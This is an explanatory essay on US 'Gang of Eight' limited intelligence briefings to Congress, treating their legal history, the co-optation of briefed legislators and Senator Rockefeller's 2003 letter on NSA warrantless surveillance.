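# Gang of Eight briefings and the co-optation of congressional overseers

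## What is a Gang of Eight briefing?

A Gang of Eight briefing is a secret report from the US executive branch to eight members of Congress about an operation that the president has decided not to disclose to the full congressional intelligence committees. Four of them lead their parties in Congress: the Speaker of the House of Representatives, the House minority leader, and the Senate's majority and minority leaders. The other four are the chair and senior minority member of each chamber's intelligence committee. Federal law has allowed this limited notification since 1980, as an exception to the rule that the president must keep both committees informed. Congress meant the exception for rare cases in which wider knowledge could wreck an operation or get people killed.

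The eight come from both parties and have enough standing to challenge a president, so defenders regard the briefings as real oversight by a small group. Critics think the briefings mainly give the executive political cover. They say members hear about a program without staff or notes, have no power to stop it, and later find the White House saying it consulted them. The law settles only part of this dispute, because several of the features critics object to most are not in it.

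### The ordinary rule

Congress paid little attention to the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) for most of the agency's first three decades. Subcommittees of the Armed Services committees nominally oversaw it, and much of the contact took place in quiet talks between CIA directors and a few senior members. *The Agency and the Hill*, a history by L. Britt Snider that the CIA published in 2008, reports no conclusive documentary evidence that anyone formally briefed those subcommittees on a specific covert operation between 1948 and the spring of 1961. Snider thought their leaders probably heard things informally.

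This arrangement ended after press reports in the 1970s about CIA surveillance of Americans who opposed the Vietnam War and about the agency's activities around elections in Chile. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence* describes how two temporary committees, led by Senator Frank Church and Representative Otis Pike, investigated the agencies in 1975, and how permanent committees followed. The Senate created its Select Committee on Intelligence in 1976, and the House its Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence in 1977.

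Section 3091 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, *General congressional oversight provisions*, now requires the president to keep those two committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, including significant ones still in preparation. Congress took the phrase from the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence explained in its report *Intelligence Oversight Act of 1980* (1980) that these words give agencies an affirmative duty to volunteer information as well as answer questions.

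Section 3093 of the U.S. Code, *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*, sets separate rules for covert action. It defines covert action as government activity to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad when the United States intends to hide its role. Secret American support for the noncommunist parties in Italy's 1948 election is an early example. The definition excludes activity whose main purpose is to gather intelligence, as well as traditional diplomatic, military and law enforcement activity. Intercepting a foreign ministry's cables is therefore intelligence collection rather than covert action, however secret it is.

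A covert action requires a finding, the president's written determination that the operation is necessary to support identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. In an emergency the president may decide first, but must make a record at the time and complete the written finding within 48 hours. Apart from that allowance, a finding cannot approve an operation after the fact. It must name every agency that will take a significant part, and it cannot authorize anything that would violate the Constitution or a statute. No agency may spend money on a covert action without a finding. The president normally reports the finding in writing to both intelligence committees, a few dozen legislators in all, as soon as possible after approval and before the operation begins.

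### How the exception arose

In April 1980 a military mission to free the American hostages in Tehran failed before it reached the city. Three helicopters developed mechanical trouble, and a helicopter then collided with a refueling plane, killing several of the rescuers. President Jimmy Carter had kept the plan from the intelligence committees because of concern about leaks, and Stansfield Turner, the director of central intelligence, briefed them only afterwards. The law seems to have allowed this. The Hughes-Ryan Amendment of 1974 required reports on CIA covert operations to as many as eight committees "in a timely fashion", which was usually read as permitting notice after the event.

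Most members of the committees sympathized with Carter. The Congressional Research Service's 2013 report *"Gang of Four" Congressional Intelligence Notifications* quotes one senior Republican on the Senate committee as saying, "To hell with the Congress." But Senator Birch Bayh, who chaired that committee, was furious. He suggested that a future president worried about leaks could tell a subcommittee of perhaps five or seven members, so that "at least somebody in the oversight mechanism would know".

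An intelligence oversight bill introduced in February 1980 was already before the Senate committee. It originally required prior notice of all significant activities to both committees, which the Carter administration had resisted. On May 6, less than two weeks after the failed rescue, the committee adopted language from Senator Daniel Inouye that let a president limit prior notice to eight leaders in extraordinary circumstances. The final law took effect that October as part of an intelligence authorization act. The executive benefited by having to report to two committees instead of seven or eight, while Congress gained a general rule of prior notice.

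The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence said that consulting senior legislators under the eight-member clause would "ensure strong oversight" and "share the President's burden on difficult decisions concerning significant activities". It added that the clause called only for consultation and "in no way suggests prior approval". On this account, the eight share the burden of a decision that remains entirely the president's. The committee did not regard this as a problem. Turner had testified that the committees' reviews changed how the CIA carried out covert actions, and that the influence was "absolutely" beneficial. William Colby, a former director, had argued that early consultation also helped the executive, which could gauge the congressional reaction and so avoid "clamorous repudiation" later.

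The sponsors also expected the eight leaders to decide when the full committees would learn of an operation, a power that has since been largely overlooked. Senator Walter Huddleston, who managed the bill on the Senate floor, said that the committees would be told "at such time the eight leaders determine is appropriate". The Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications*, another report from 2013, cites that remark alongside the statute's instruction that the president and the committees each establish procedures. The sponsors planned for the committees to write rules on how the eight would pass information along, but neither committee's rules appear to cover this.

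### What the president must do

Before Congress amended the law in 2010, the U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* (2009) attached a handful of conditions to a limited notification. The president had to determine that restricting access was essential "to meet extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests of the United States". The eight had to hear before the operation started, and again if it changed significantly. The president owed a statement of the reasons for limiting access, though nothing required the statement to be in writing. A signed copy of the finding went to the chair of each intelligence committee. The other six members had no statutory right to a copy. (The 2010 amendments, among other things, put the reasons in writing and added a review after 180 days.)

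The White House alone decides whether the circumstances are extraordinary, and the statute does not define them. Congress tried to narrow the standard in 1991, when it rewrote the law after the Iran-Contra affair, in which officials under President Ronald Reagan secretly sold arms to Iran and sent profits to rebels in Nicaragua. The House and Senate negotiators wrote that a president should use the procedure only for a covert action "of such extraordinary sensitivity or risk to life" that as few people as possible should know of it. They expected the executive to apply the same restriction to its own officials. This is a usable test, because it is hard to justify telling only eight members of Congress about a program that hundreds of people in the government know about. But the negotiators put it in an explanatory statement, and the words "risk to life" were never added to the statute.

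The 1991 rewrite also narrowed the clause. The 1980 version applied to any "significant anticipated intelligence activity", which included some collection and counterintelligence. Since 1991 the clause has been part of the section on covert action and has applied only to findings. The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2023) notes that, in practice, Gang of Eight notifications also occur for especially sensitive activities other than covert action, although no statute addresses these notifications.

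If a president decides not to tell even the eight, the law requires the president to "fully inform" both full committees "in a timely fashion" and to explain the delay. Reagan signed a finding for the Iran arms sales in January 1986, and Congress learned of them that November from a report in the Middle Eastern press. At a House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence hearing, *Hearing on H.R. 1013 and Other Proposals* (1987), Speaker Jim Wright argued that the law let a president limit prior notice but never withhold it from everyone. That was a generous reading, since the statute had a separate provision for operations begun without notice. Wright's examples of proper limited notice were the invasion of Grenada and the bombing of Libya, both military operations. White House officials told congressional leaders about Grenada at around ten in the evening, some seven hours before the invasion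 began. Wright heard about Libya over a secure telephone at an FBI office in Fort Worth, less than two hours before the bombing. It is hard to see what advice anyone could have given in that time.

The two branches never agreed on what "timely" means. The 1991 negotiators took it to mean "within a few days". President George H. W. Bush replied in a letter that he expected to give notice within that time, and that he would base any longer delay on his constitutional authority.

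Oddly, under these rules, a president who told nobody about an operation later had to inform both committees fully, but one who told the eight did not. Before 2010, the section set no date by which the other committee members had to be told. The Congressional Research Service's 2023 report describes the duty of timely notice as following every Gang of Eight briefing, but the U.S. Code imposes it only when the president has told neither the committees nor the eight. The general duty to keep the committees informed still applied, subject to a proviso about protecting secrets. Congress seems to have intended a short period of extra secrecy around a single operation, but the text it passed could allow a much longer one.

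None of these forms of notice gives members a veto, because Section 3091 provides that an intelligence activity can start without the committees' approval. The rule goes back to the 1976 debate over creating the Senate committee, when Senator Howard Baker asked for language making clear that the aim was "prior consultation" and "not prior consent or approval". Members can object, and Congress controls funding, but the president may proceed despite their objections.

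### The Gang of Four

The executive often briefs only the four leaders of the intelligence committees on sensitive work other than covert action. This Gang of Four, sometimes called the Four Corners, has no basis in statute or in either committee's rules. The practice is older than the committees, and their leaders have generally accepted it. Bayh recalled hearing of matters the president would not share with the whole committee and suggesting to the vice chairman, Barry Goldwater, that "we keep it to ourselves".

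A Gang of Eight notification legally obliges the president to make a determination, give reasons and hand over a finding, while an intelligence agency can arrange a Gang of Four briefing without any of these. Officials who defend Gang of Four briefings cite the opening words of section 3092 of the U.S. Code, *Reporting of intelligence activities other than covert actions*, which requires agencies to inform the committees "to the extent consistent with due regard" for protecting sensitive sources and methods. James Clapper, as nominee for director of national intelligence, said this clause gave the director some latitude over how to inform the committees, but not over whether to inform them.

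Other parts of the same law count against that reading. Section 3092 requires written reports to the committees on significant anticipated activities, whereas Gang of Four briefings are generally oral. Under section 3091, as published by FindLaw, nothing in the law authorizes withholding information from the committees on the ground that telling them would be an unauthorized disclosure. Some critics have concluded that Gang of Four briefings are unlawful, but the "due regard" clause is loose enough for the executive to argue otherwise.

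### Staff, notes and colleagues

By most accounts, members can do little with what they hear in these briefings. Representative Jane Harman, a senior Democrat who had attended such briefings, wrote to President George W. Bush in January 2006 that participants "cannot take notes, seek the advice of their counsel", or discuss the issues with committee colleagues. Representative Silvestre Reyes, who chaired the House committee during the same administration, said he could not bring lawyers or subject experts to restricted briefings. "We were at a huge disadvantage," he said, because the administration and the agencies "called the shots". The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2018) described limited notifications as taking place "without any written record or notetaking".

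Sections 3091 to 3093 do not forbid notes, exclude cleared staff or stop a committee chair from talking to other members of the committee. In 2013, the Congressional Research Service found that arguably no statute restricts how the leaders share what they learn with their committees, and that apparently none governs access for cleared staff. It reported elsewhere that, according to members who took part, the executive branch had insisted on whatever procedures exist.

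The committees allowed this by never writing the rules that the 1980 sponsors expected. They have sometimes agreed informally on how they would be notified. In the 1980s the Senate committee signed an agreement with William Casey, Reagan's director of central intelligence, on how he would report covert actions. According to the Congressional Research Service (2006), the two sides added a promise in 1986 of advance notice when significant military equipment was to be supplied to an ongoing operation for the first time. They reportedly did so several months after Reagan signed a finding, unknown to the committee, that sent missiles to Iran.

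It is unclear how uniformly the restrictions apply. Committee staff directors have sometimes attended Gang of Four briefings. Bayh and Goldwater decided a couple of times to tell their whole committee, and House committee leaders have reportedly shared some briefings with their party leaders. The strongest complaints come from members who served under one administration and quarreled with it. Their complaints may be accurate, but this limits how far they generalize. In 2013 the Congressional Research Service said it was still unclear whether presidents had limited the procedure to highly sensitive covert actions, whether they had given their reasons, and whether the eight had ever chosen to inform the committees.

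### The case for telling only a few

The argument for limited notification begins with protecting the people who carry out the operations. Each additional person who knows a secret adds some risk of disclosure, which can get people killed in a hostage rescue or an operation that depends on one foreign agent. In the CIA history, Snider observed that Congress has largely accepted this reasoning for espionage, and that the committees assert a right to learn the identities of clandestine agents but have rarely found that they need them.

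Supporters also argue that the likely alternative to these briefings is silence. Before the 1980 clause created the eight-member option, Carter told neither committee. If the president is going to distrust the committees anyway, a bipartisan group that can take objections directly to the president is better than nothing. This seems to me the better of the two arguments, although the Iran arms sales show its limit, since Reagan had the eight-member option and did not use it.

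The evidence that Congress leaks is too weak to support the argument. The Texas Observer (1980) reported that when Bayh pressed Turner at a public hearing that spring, Turner conceded that he knew of no leak of a sensitive operation from Capitol Hill. By then, the Hughes-Ryan rules had entitled as many as eight committees to covert action reports for more than five years. Some leaks may still have gone undetected, and exposing even one rescue mission would do serious harm.

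Even at its strongest, the security argument justifies restricting a briefing to a few people for a limited time. It is a weaker reason to exclude a committee lawyer who already has the necessary clearance, or to forbid notes that would stay in a government safe. As nominee for CIA director in 2009, Leon Panetta accepted that it may be prudent to tell only the committees' leaders when disclosure would put lives at risk. He also promised to seek an understanding with those leaders about when the full committees should be fully informed.

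## How can a briefing weaken the person briefed?

The senators who drafted the 1980 exception expected the eight leaders to "share the President's burden". When an organization shares its burdens with outsiders but keeps its decisions to itself, the result can be what the sociologist Philip Selznick called co-optation. He developed the idea in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), a study of the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal corporation that Congress created in 1933 to build dams, generate electricity and develop a poor region of the South. The TVA faced possible opposition from established farm interests and often dealt with them by bringing them in. In the definition that Betz (1964) quotes in *Philip Selznick*, a thesis on Selznick's theory, an organization co-opts people by "absorbing new elements into the leadership or policy determining structure" to head off a threat to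 itself.

Outsiders can gain real power through co-optation. The TVA ran its farm program through the agricultural colleges of the valley states, and the colleges and their allies in the American Farm Bureau Federation came to influence TVA policy on other matters, including the ownership of land around its reservoirs. Selznick called this informal co-optation, since the agency did not want to publicize how much it had given up. In formal co-optation, people receive titles, duties and a visible connection to a program. They share responsibility for its decisions, but officials still make them. Selznick's example was the local farmers' associations that helped run the TVA's fertilizer demonstrations.

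An organization's conduct changes when outsiders gain power. *Desperately Seeking Selznick*, an analysis of five years of performance data from 500 organizations, argues that an agency's partners can bias its work toward its more advantaged clients. If outsiders gain only responsibility, the policy stays the same and becomes harder to attack. One way to tell which has happened in a secret program is to ask whether a legislator's objection changed anything about it.

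The eight leaders are much stronger than a farmers' association. They hold elected office, do not owe their positions to the president, and lead the body that controls the government's money. A briefing can co-opt them only if something keeps them from using these advantages.

### The five conditions

The first condition is that the executive chooses whether to brief the full committees, the eight or only the four committee leaders. A president cannot simply pick sympathetic legislators, because the eight hold their places by office. But the choice can leave out the legislators who know the subject best, such as a committee member who has spent years on surveillance law and holds no leadership post. It also gives the executive an impressive bipartisan list of names to cite later.

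Kitrosser (2008), in *Congressional Oversight of National Security Activities*, calls rules that direct secrets to a small group "information funnels". She thinks they are a sensible compromise between secrecy and openness if the group is large, capable and powerful enough to understand a program and have a real chance of influencing it, but small enough to limit both leaks and the fear of leaks. An executive that picks the group can keep it small without ensuring that it can understand or influence the program.

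Members also need help judging what they hear. Kitrosser quotes a former counsel to intelligence committee leaders of both parties, who thought it unrealistic to expect legislators working alone to sort through complex legal questions, investigate the facts and draft a response. Few members arrive with the relevant expertise. Zegart found in *The Roots of Weak Congressional Intelligence Oversight* that only two of the 535 members of the 2009–2010 Congress had ever worked in an intelligence agency. Bob Graham, a former chair of the Senate intelligence committee, told her that members usually needed half of their eight-year term on the committee to learn the basics.

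A member without help therefore depends on the officials who want to run the program. Scholars disagree about how much such dependence matters in general. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins 1994) describes one camp that assumes expert officials will systematically mislead legislators, and another that assumes oversight will correct them. Even on the more optimistic view, oversight has to take place, and a single oral presentation with no one to check it is poor oversight. If the program later turns out to be unlawful, the member will look careless or complicit.

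Staff would not fully solve this. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Candid Look at the Senate Intelligence Committee* notes that former intelligence employees are overrepresented on the committees' professional staff. They bring expertise and already hold clearances, but those who hope to return to their old agencies may be reluctant to cause trouble.

The third condition, that the member cannot tell others, probably limits a legislator's choices the most. Legislators get most things done by persuading other legislators. A member who must keep a briefing secret even from committee colleagues can complain to the briefer or write to the president, but cannot gather votes. *Congressional Oversight of Modern Warfare* (Hathaway, Kuehne and colleagues, 2021) proposes, among other reforms, allowing members to share classified information with one another in limited, clearly defined circumstances.

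Pozen (2010), in *Deep Secrecy*, sorts government secrets by how many people know of them, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and how soon they learn it. Pozen calls a secret shallow when members of the public understand that officials are keeping particular information from them, and deep when a small group of similarly placed officials hides even the fact that it is hiding something. Telling eight legislators makes a deep secret somewhat shallower, because it brings in people from another branch of government and usually another party. But the secret remains as deep as before for everyone else in Congress, and they cannot press the eight for answers about a program they do not suspect exists.

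Kitrosser concedes that officials may speak more frankly when they brief only a few members who have promised silence. Those members would be better informed, but no more able to act on what they learned.

Fourth, the member has no vote, and so has trouble proving later that silence was not assent. The full committees have no veto either, but they can hold a closed hearing, vote on money in the annual intelligence bill and leave a record of who opposed what. Block (2020), in *Turf Wars*, quotes Vicki Divoll, a former general counsel of the Senate committee, who argued that four members cannot by themselves exercise Congress's constitutional authority.

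A briefed member may have influence even without a vote. Pete Hoekstra, the senior Republican on the House committee in 2009, called it "nuts" to think that presidents ignore congressional leaders. In a news report that Block cites, Hoekstra said he had complained to President George W. Bush at least once and got a policy changed. If that is right, the briefing gave Hoekstra a little of the power that Selznick associated with informal co-optation. Belonging to the same party as Bush may have helped him.

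The final condition is that the executive later cites the briefing as consultation or consent. Bush administration officials did this after the press revealed that the National Security Agency had been monitoring some international calls without warrants. Kitrosser found that they often said they had informed "Congress", without mentioning how few members they had told. Members had promised not to mention the program at all, but Dan Bartlett, a White House adviser, said that they would have been "screaming from the mountaintops" had they thought the activity illegal. Attorney General Alberto Gonzales told senators that it was too easy an excuse to say that members could do nothing about a secret program they believed unlawful.

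This last condition can make a restricted briefing harmful to the member, not merely ineffective. A colleague who heard nothing can denounce the program as soon as it becomes public, while the briefed member has to explain months or years of silence, possibly without being free to describe what the briefers left out. The prospect of that explanation can affect the member's behavior long before any exposure, because someone who has kept quiet about a doubtful program has a personal reason to hope it stays secret.

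A briefing can weaken a member even when the official acts in good faith. The official may restrict the briefing out of a sincere fear of leaks, hope for honest advice, and cite the briefing as a defense only after a scandal breaks. The member is then in much the same position as if the official had planned that defense from the start.

### Bribery, agreement and exclusion

Co-optation differs from bribery because the member need not receive anything in return. Access to secrets confers some status, and a legislator might stay quiet to keep that access, but the five conditions would weaken even a member who cared about neither.

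Co-optation also differs from ideological sympathy. A legislator who hears everything, consults lawyers, remains free to object and still supports the program is an ally. But allies and co-opted opponents both stay silent in public, so observers cannot tell them apart by silence alone.

Exclusion means telling overseers nothing, or telling them only after the event, as in the Iran arms sales. Congress then has no chance to advise, but legislators are free to attack the program once they find out, because none of them has to account for having known. A president who expects exposure may therefore prefer a restricted briefing to silence.

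People on Capitol Hill have also used the word co-optation for a slower process, in which overseers grow too friendly with an agency over years of contact. Zegart reports that many defend term limits on the intelligence committees as a guard against it. The House has limited service to four terms since 1977, and the Senate had its own limit until 2005. She doubts this explanation because Congress has not applied the same reasoning to the armed services committees, where the danger presumably also exists. Unlike this gradual familiarity, a restricted briefing can compromise a newly elected leader in one afternoon.

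### An invented example

An example with invented numbers shows how much the lack of help can matter. Suppose that one secret program in five is unlawful. A member judging alone is right 60% of the time, whether the program is lawful or not, while a member with staff and counsel is right 90% of the time. Objecting may sour relations with the White House, lose the member access and, if the program is lawful, obstruct useful work. So each member objects only when the chance that the program is unlawful is above 50%.

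If 20 of 100 programs are unlawful, the lone member correctly suspects 12 of the unlawful ones (60%) and wrongly suspects 32 of the 80 lawful ones (40%). Only 12 of those 44 suspicions, or about 27%, are right. The member with help suspects 18 unlawful programs and 8 lawful ones, so 18 of 26 suspicions, or about 69%, are right.

| Out of 100 programs | Member alone | Member with staff and counsel |
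|---|---|---|
| Unlawful, and look unlawful | 12 | 18 |
| Lawful, but look unlawful | 32 | 8 |
| Chance that a suspicion is right | 27% | 69% |
| Objections | 0 | 26 |
| Unlawful programs that draw no objection | 20 | 2 |

The lone member never objects, because each time they correctly reason that the program is probably lawful despite appearances, not because they are lazy or timid. Yet in both columns the executive can truthfully say it told Congress about all 100 programs.

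In the second column, the lack of an objection is also some evidence that a program is lawful. Of the 74 programs that the member with help does not object to, only 2 are unlawful, or about 3%. When the lone member stays silent, the chance that the program is unlawful is still 20%, the same as with no briefing. People who hear only that senior legislators knew and did not object may assume that the legislators had proper help, and so put far too much weight on their silence.

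The result no longer holds if objecting becomes easier. Suppose a member could ask a cleared lawyer outside the agency to take a second look, and that this was worth doing whenever the chance of illegality was above 25%. If nothing else changes, the 27% chance that a suspicious program is unlawful is now enough to justify objecting. The lone member objects to all 44 suspicious programs and catches 12 of the 20 unlawful ones. But 32 of the objections are mistaken, so officials might soon learn to disregard them.

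In general, if *p* is the share of programs that are unlawful and *a* is the member's accuracy, the chance that a suspicion is right is *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*)). This exceeds one half exactly when *p* + *a* is greater than 1. If one program in five is unlawful, a member must be right more than 80% of the time before a suspicion justifies an objection. If frank discussion in a small meeting could raise accuracy that far, the case against excluding staff would be much weaker.

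Letting the members compare notes would also help. Suppose eight people are each right 60% of the time, make independent mistakes, and can pool their opinions. If they object only when six or more think a program unlawful, they are more likely to be right than wrong when they object. Over 100 programs, they would on average object to about 6 of the unlawful ones and 4 of the lawful ones, which is far from good but better than catching none. Real members would probably do less well, because they hear the same presentation and would tend to make the same mistakes.

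The example leaves out deterrence, a possible benefit of any briefing. Some of the intelligence officials Zegart interviewed spoke of "the threat of the green felt table", meaning that the thought of a future congressional hearing can stop an agency from trying something. From the outside, this deterrence looks like no oversight. A restricted briefing might also deter some programs, if officials would be embarrassed to describe them to a political opponent, but less so once officials have learned that the opponent never objects.

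### Why nobody else raises the alarm

In most areas of government, a poorly informed legislator can rely on other people to notice trouble. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, compared two ways of watching an agency. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress inspects a sample of the agency's work on its own initiative. In "fire alarm" oversight, it gives citizens and interest groups the means to examine agency decisions and complain, and steps in when it receives complaints. Legislators sensibly prefer to wait for alarms, since patrols take time and mostly find nothing wrong. On this view, a Congress that holds few hearings on an agency may still be overseeing it well.

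Fire-alarm oversight depends on informed outsiders to alert Congress, and secret programs have hardly any. A factory owner knows when an inspector has fined him, but the target of a covert operation or a wiretap usually doesn't know it exists. Mary Sturtevant, a Senate intelligence committee staff member, wrote in a 1992 article excerpted by the Federation of American Scientists that the committee was "especially reliant on information provided by the very Community we hope to oversee". She added that few constituents both had legitimate access to intelligence programs and wanted to bring information forward. When a program is a deep secret, journalists and advocacy groups lack even the general suspicion that might lead them to start looking.

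Organized interests are also scarce. Zegart found that only 1,101 of the 25,189 groups in a 2008 directory, about 4%, dealt with foreign policy, and intelligence attracts even less attention. Companies that make spy satellites have to lobby for them in private, unlike fighter plane makers, who can lobby openly.

The alarm is often a leak to the press, perhaps years after the program began. Someone in Congress then has to respond. Hall and Miler (2008) note that oversight procedures can reduce the need for individual legislators to intervene in agency decisions but do not eliminate it. The leaders of the intelligence committees would be the obvious people to lead an investigation. But if they attended the briefings, any serious inquiry will also have to examine what they knew and why they did nothing. That makes their position as investigators awkward and gives the executive's defenders an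 easy way to change the subject.

### Two rival explanations

Members may stay silent because they prefer not to know, and the conditions of the briefing may have little to do with it. Intelligence work wins few votes, and members cannot tell constituents much about it. MacDonald and McGrath (2016) observe that committees and their chairs can use oversight to look good to interest groups and constituents, a reward that is mostly unavailable when the work is secret. Zegart found that the House intelligence committee held 23 hearings in 2005, counting classified ones, while the Foreign Affairs Committee held 104. She attributes much of the weakness of oversight to electoral incentives and turf battles within Congress, and only part of it to executive secrecy.

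Some historical evidence supports this explanation. Congress's lack of curiosity predates the 1980 exception. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress generally trusted the agencies to regulate themselves in the CIA's early decades. The committees also could have written rules for the eight without the president's permission, so their failure to do so looks more like indifference than helplessness.

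The members may instead have agreed with the program. Leaders who heard about a new counterterrorism measure soon after September 11, 2001, may have thought it necessary and lawful, or necessary even if unlawful. Some might later have recalled being powerless because that was more convenient than admitting they had agreed.

These explanations predict different behavior. Members who would rather not know would decline offers of staff or further sessions and ask few questions, even in full committee, where they have more help. Members who agree with the program would keep supporting it after it becomes public, and vote to continue it once they have seen the legal arguments. Co-opted members would request help that the executive refuses, and object in private while staying silent in public, and officials would respond to critics by pointing to the briefing.

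The most useful comparison would be between reactions to a program that the executive described first to a few leaders and later to a full committee with staff. If objections multiplied when the audience widened, the restrictions probably mattered; otherwise, indifference or agreement would be the simpler explanation. The comparison could mislead if new facts emerged or the political mood changed between the briefings. Separating the president's party from the opposition would help, because the president's allies should be more likely to agree with the program.

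These explanations can also be true together. A member with little interest in intelligence work is easier to co-opt because they will not fight for a lawyer or a second meeting. An early supporter who develops doubts may find it risky to voice them because of their earlier silence.

Statements made after a program becomes public are weak evidence for any of these accounts, because officials then have a reason to exaggerate how much they disclosed and members how much they objected. Documents from the time of the briefings are more reliable, especially those written with no reason to expect publication, such as Senator Jay Rockefeller's handwritten 2003 letter to Vice President Dick Cheney.

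## What happened after Senator Rockefeller was briefed on warrantless surveillance?

Jay Rockefeller, a West Virginia Democrat, became vice chairman of the Senate intelligence committee in January 2003. On October 4, 2001, about three weeks after the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush had authorized the surveillance program that Rockefeller would later protest. Bush renewed it roughly every 45 days until it ended in early 2007.

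### What the program collected

After the attacks, Cheney asked, through CIA director George Tenet, whether the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, could do more against terrorism. Michael Hayden, the NSA's director, replied that it could do nothing more within its existing powers, and then worked out with his staff what it might do with greater ones. Cheney's counsel, David Addington, drafted the order that Bush signed. According to the NSA Office of the Inspector General's *NSA IG Report* (2009), a classified draft that later leaked, the order allowed the NSA to collect the content of telephone calls and internet messages, as well as their metadata, meaning records of who contacted whom and when. To collect content, the NSA needed probable cause to believe that one party was in Afghanistan or involved in international terrorism. The rule for metadata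 was much looser, allowing collection if at least one party was outside the United States or if the agency did not know any party to be an American citizen.

The obstacle was the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA), which generally requires an order from a special secret court for this kind of surveillance inside the United States. The NSA planned to collect from cables on American soil, so it would ordinarily have needed such orders for metadata as well as content. In 1999 the agency had proposed a more cautious form of metadata analysis, in which even its own analysts would not see the American phone numbers, and the Justice Department replied that FISA did not permit it.

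NSA officials thought the court process was too slow. A request took four to six weeks on average, and the emergency procedure took at least a day, by which time a terrorist could have changed phones. These were decent reasons to change the law, and shortly after September 11 the House intelligence committee asked the NSA to help draft an amendment that would let the president authorize such surveillance without a court order. On September 20 the agency's general counsel asked Alberto Gonzales, then the White House counsel, whether the idea had merit. The NSA's inspector general found no record of a reply, and only anecdotal evidence that the effort lapsed because officials feared a public debate would expose intelligence methods.

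The administration relied on a secret legal opinion instead. John Yoo, a deputy in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, completed it on November 2, 2001, about a month after the program began. Yoo argued that FISA would be unconstitutional if it restricted the president's power to conduct searches for national security. In 2008 Congress ordered the inspectors general of five agencies to review the program. Their *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009) describes later government lawyers' objections to his opinion. Yoo had not discussed a section of FISA that allows warrantless surveillance for 15 days after a declaration of war, although it suggests that Congress meant the law to apply in wartime. He had also omitted *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer*, a leading Supreme Court case on how the Constitution divides power between presidents and Congress.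 Yoo's successors preferred to argue that Congress had implicitly permitted the surveillance in September 2001, when it authorized military force against those responsible for the attacks, but they doubted that this covered everything the NSA was doing.

### Who heard about it

On October 2, 2001, two days before Bush signed the order, Hayden briefed the House intelligence committee on a smaller step he had taken under existing law. The NSA had begun targeting certain foreign telephone numbers that it associated with terrorists, on lines into the United States. Hayden later told members of the Senate committee by telephone. The new program was more legally doubtful, but fewer members of Congress heard about it. Bush explicitly limited briefings to Congress on October 5, according to emptywheel's *Warrantless Wiretap Memos Timeline*, from a blog critical of the administration.

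Nancy Pelosi, the senior Democrat on the House committee, wrote to the NSA on October 11 with concerns about the president's authority to wiretap. On October 25, Hayden and White House officials briefed Pelosi and the three other leaders of the intelligence committees. About 90 NSA employees had clearance for the program within its first week.

In May 2006 the administration declassified a list of its briefings, which emptywheel's *FISA and the Warrantless Wiretap Briefings* (2008) summarizes. That summary and the inspectors general's account give most of the important dates from before the press revealed the program.

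| Date | Legislators briefed |
|---|---|
| October 25, 2001 | Nancy Pelosi, Porter Goss, Bob Graham and Richard Shelby, the four committee leaders |
| December 2001 | Daniel Inouye and Ted Stevens, of the Senate's defense appropriations subcommittee |
| January 29, 2003 | Committee leaders, including Rockefeller and Jane Harman, both new to their posts |
| July 17, 2003 | Rockefeller, Harman, Goss and Pat Roberts, the four committee leaders |
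| March 10, 2004 | All eight leaders |
| March 11, 2004 | Tom DeLay, the House majority leader |
| September 2004 | Pete Hoekstra, the new chair of the House committee, alone |
| February 3, 2005 | Harry Reid, the new Senate minority leader, alone |

The briefings were mostly for the Gang of Four, although Bush's defenders often said the whole Gang of Eight was regularly informed. The eight leaders heard the same briefing only once before December 2005. Inouye and Stevens probably learned of the program because their subcommittee handled the NSA's money.

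The Offices of Inspectors General counted about 49 briefings through January 2007, 17 of them before the press disclosure. USA Today's *Congress told 30 times about NSA programs* (2006) reported that 15 of the 30 briefings on the declassified list came before the disclosure. The inspectors general included briefings of congressional staff, which may explain some of the difference. Renewing the program every 45 days would have meant more than thirty renewals by December 2005, so either count gives roughly one briefing for every two renewals. The table lists fifteen legislators briefed in just over four years, several of them only once.

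### The letter of July 17, 2003

Cheney, Tenet and Hayden met the four committee leaders on July 17, 2003, and Rockefeller wrote to Cheney by hand the same day to "reiterate" his concerns. Talking Points Memo, a political news site, later called the meeting Rockefeller's first briefing on the program, but emptywheel's *Jane Harman v Jello Jay Compare and Contrast* (2008), which reprints the letter, counts it as the second. The word "reiterate" does not settle the question, because he may have been repeating something he had said at the meeting a few hours earlier.

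Rockefeller wrote to Cheney that the activities raised "profound oversight issues" and that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney". Because the security restrictions kept him from consulting staff or counsel, he felt unable to evaluate the activities fully, "much less endorse" them. He said he could not resolve his concerns without more information and independent legal or technical expertise. He did not call the program illegal or ask Cheney to stop it, but he refused in advance to let the briefing count as his approval.

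Rockefeller wrote that the meeting had reminded him of Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon research project that aimed to find terrorists by searching very large collections of records. John Poindexter, Reagan's national security adviser during the Iran-Contra affair, ran the project. Rockefeller wrote that the resemblance was "exacerbating my concern" about where the administration was heading on security and surveillance, according to the letter as reproduced by Daily Kos (2005).

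Congress was then shutting down Poindexter's project. In February 2003 Bush signed a law that would end its funding after 90 days, as emptywheel's *TIA and TSP Timing* (2007) recounts, and the Pentagon renamed the project when the 90 days ran out. On July 18, the day after Cheney's briefing, the Senate voted unanimously to block its funding. Rockefeller and his colleagues could openly reject Poindexter's project, but he could not tell most of them about a secret program that reminded him of it.

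Rockefeller's comparison to Total Information Awareness also hints at what he had been told. In 2005 Bush confirmed only that the program intercepted international calls and messages involving suspected members or associates of al-Qaeda. The program's collection of metadata on huge numbers of people's communications resembles Total Information Awareness much more closely. The briefers may have described that collection too, but Rockefeller's letter is too guarded for us to be sure. He referred only to "sensitive intelligence issues", which protected the secret and later made the letter easier to release, but also means nobody can check from the letter whether he had understood the program correctly.

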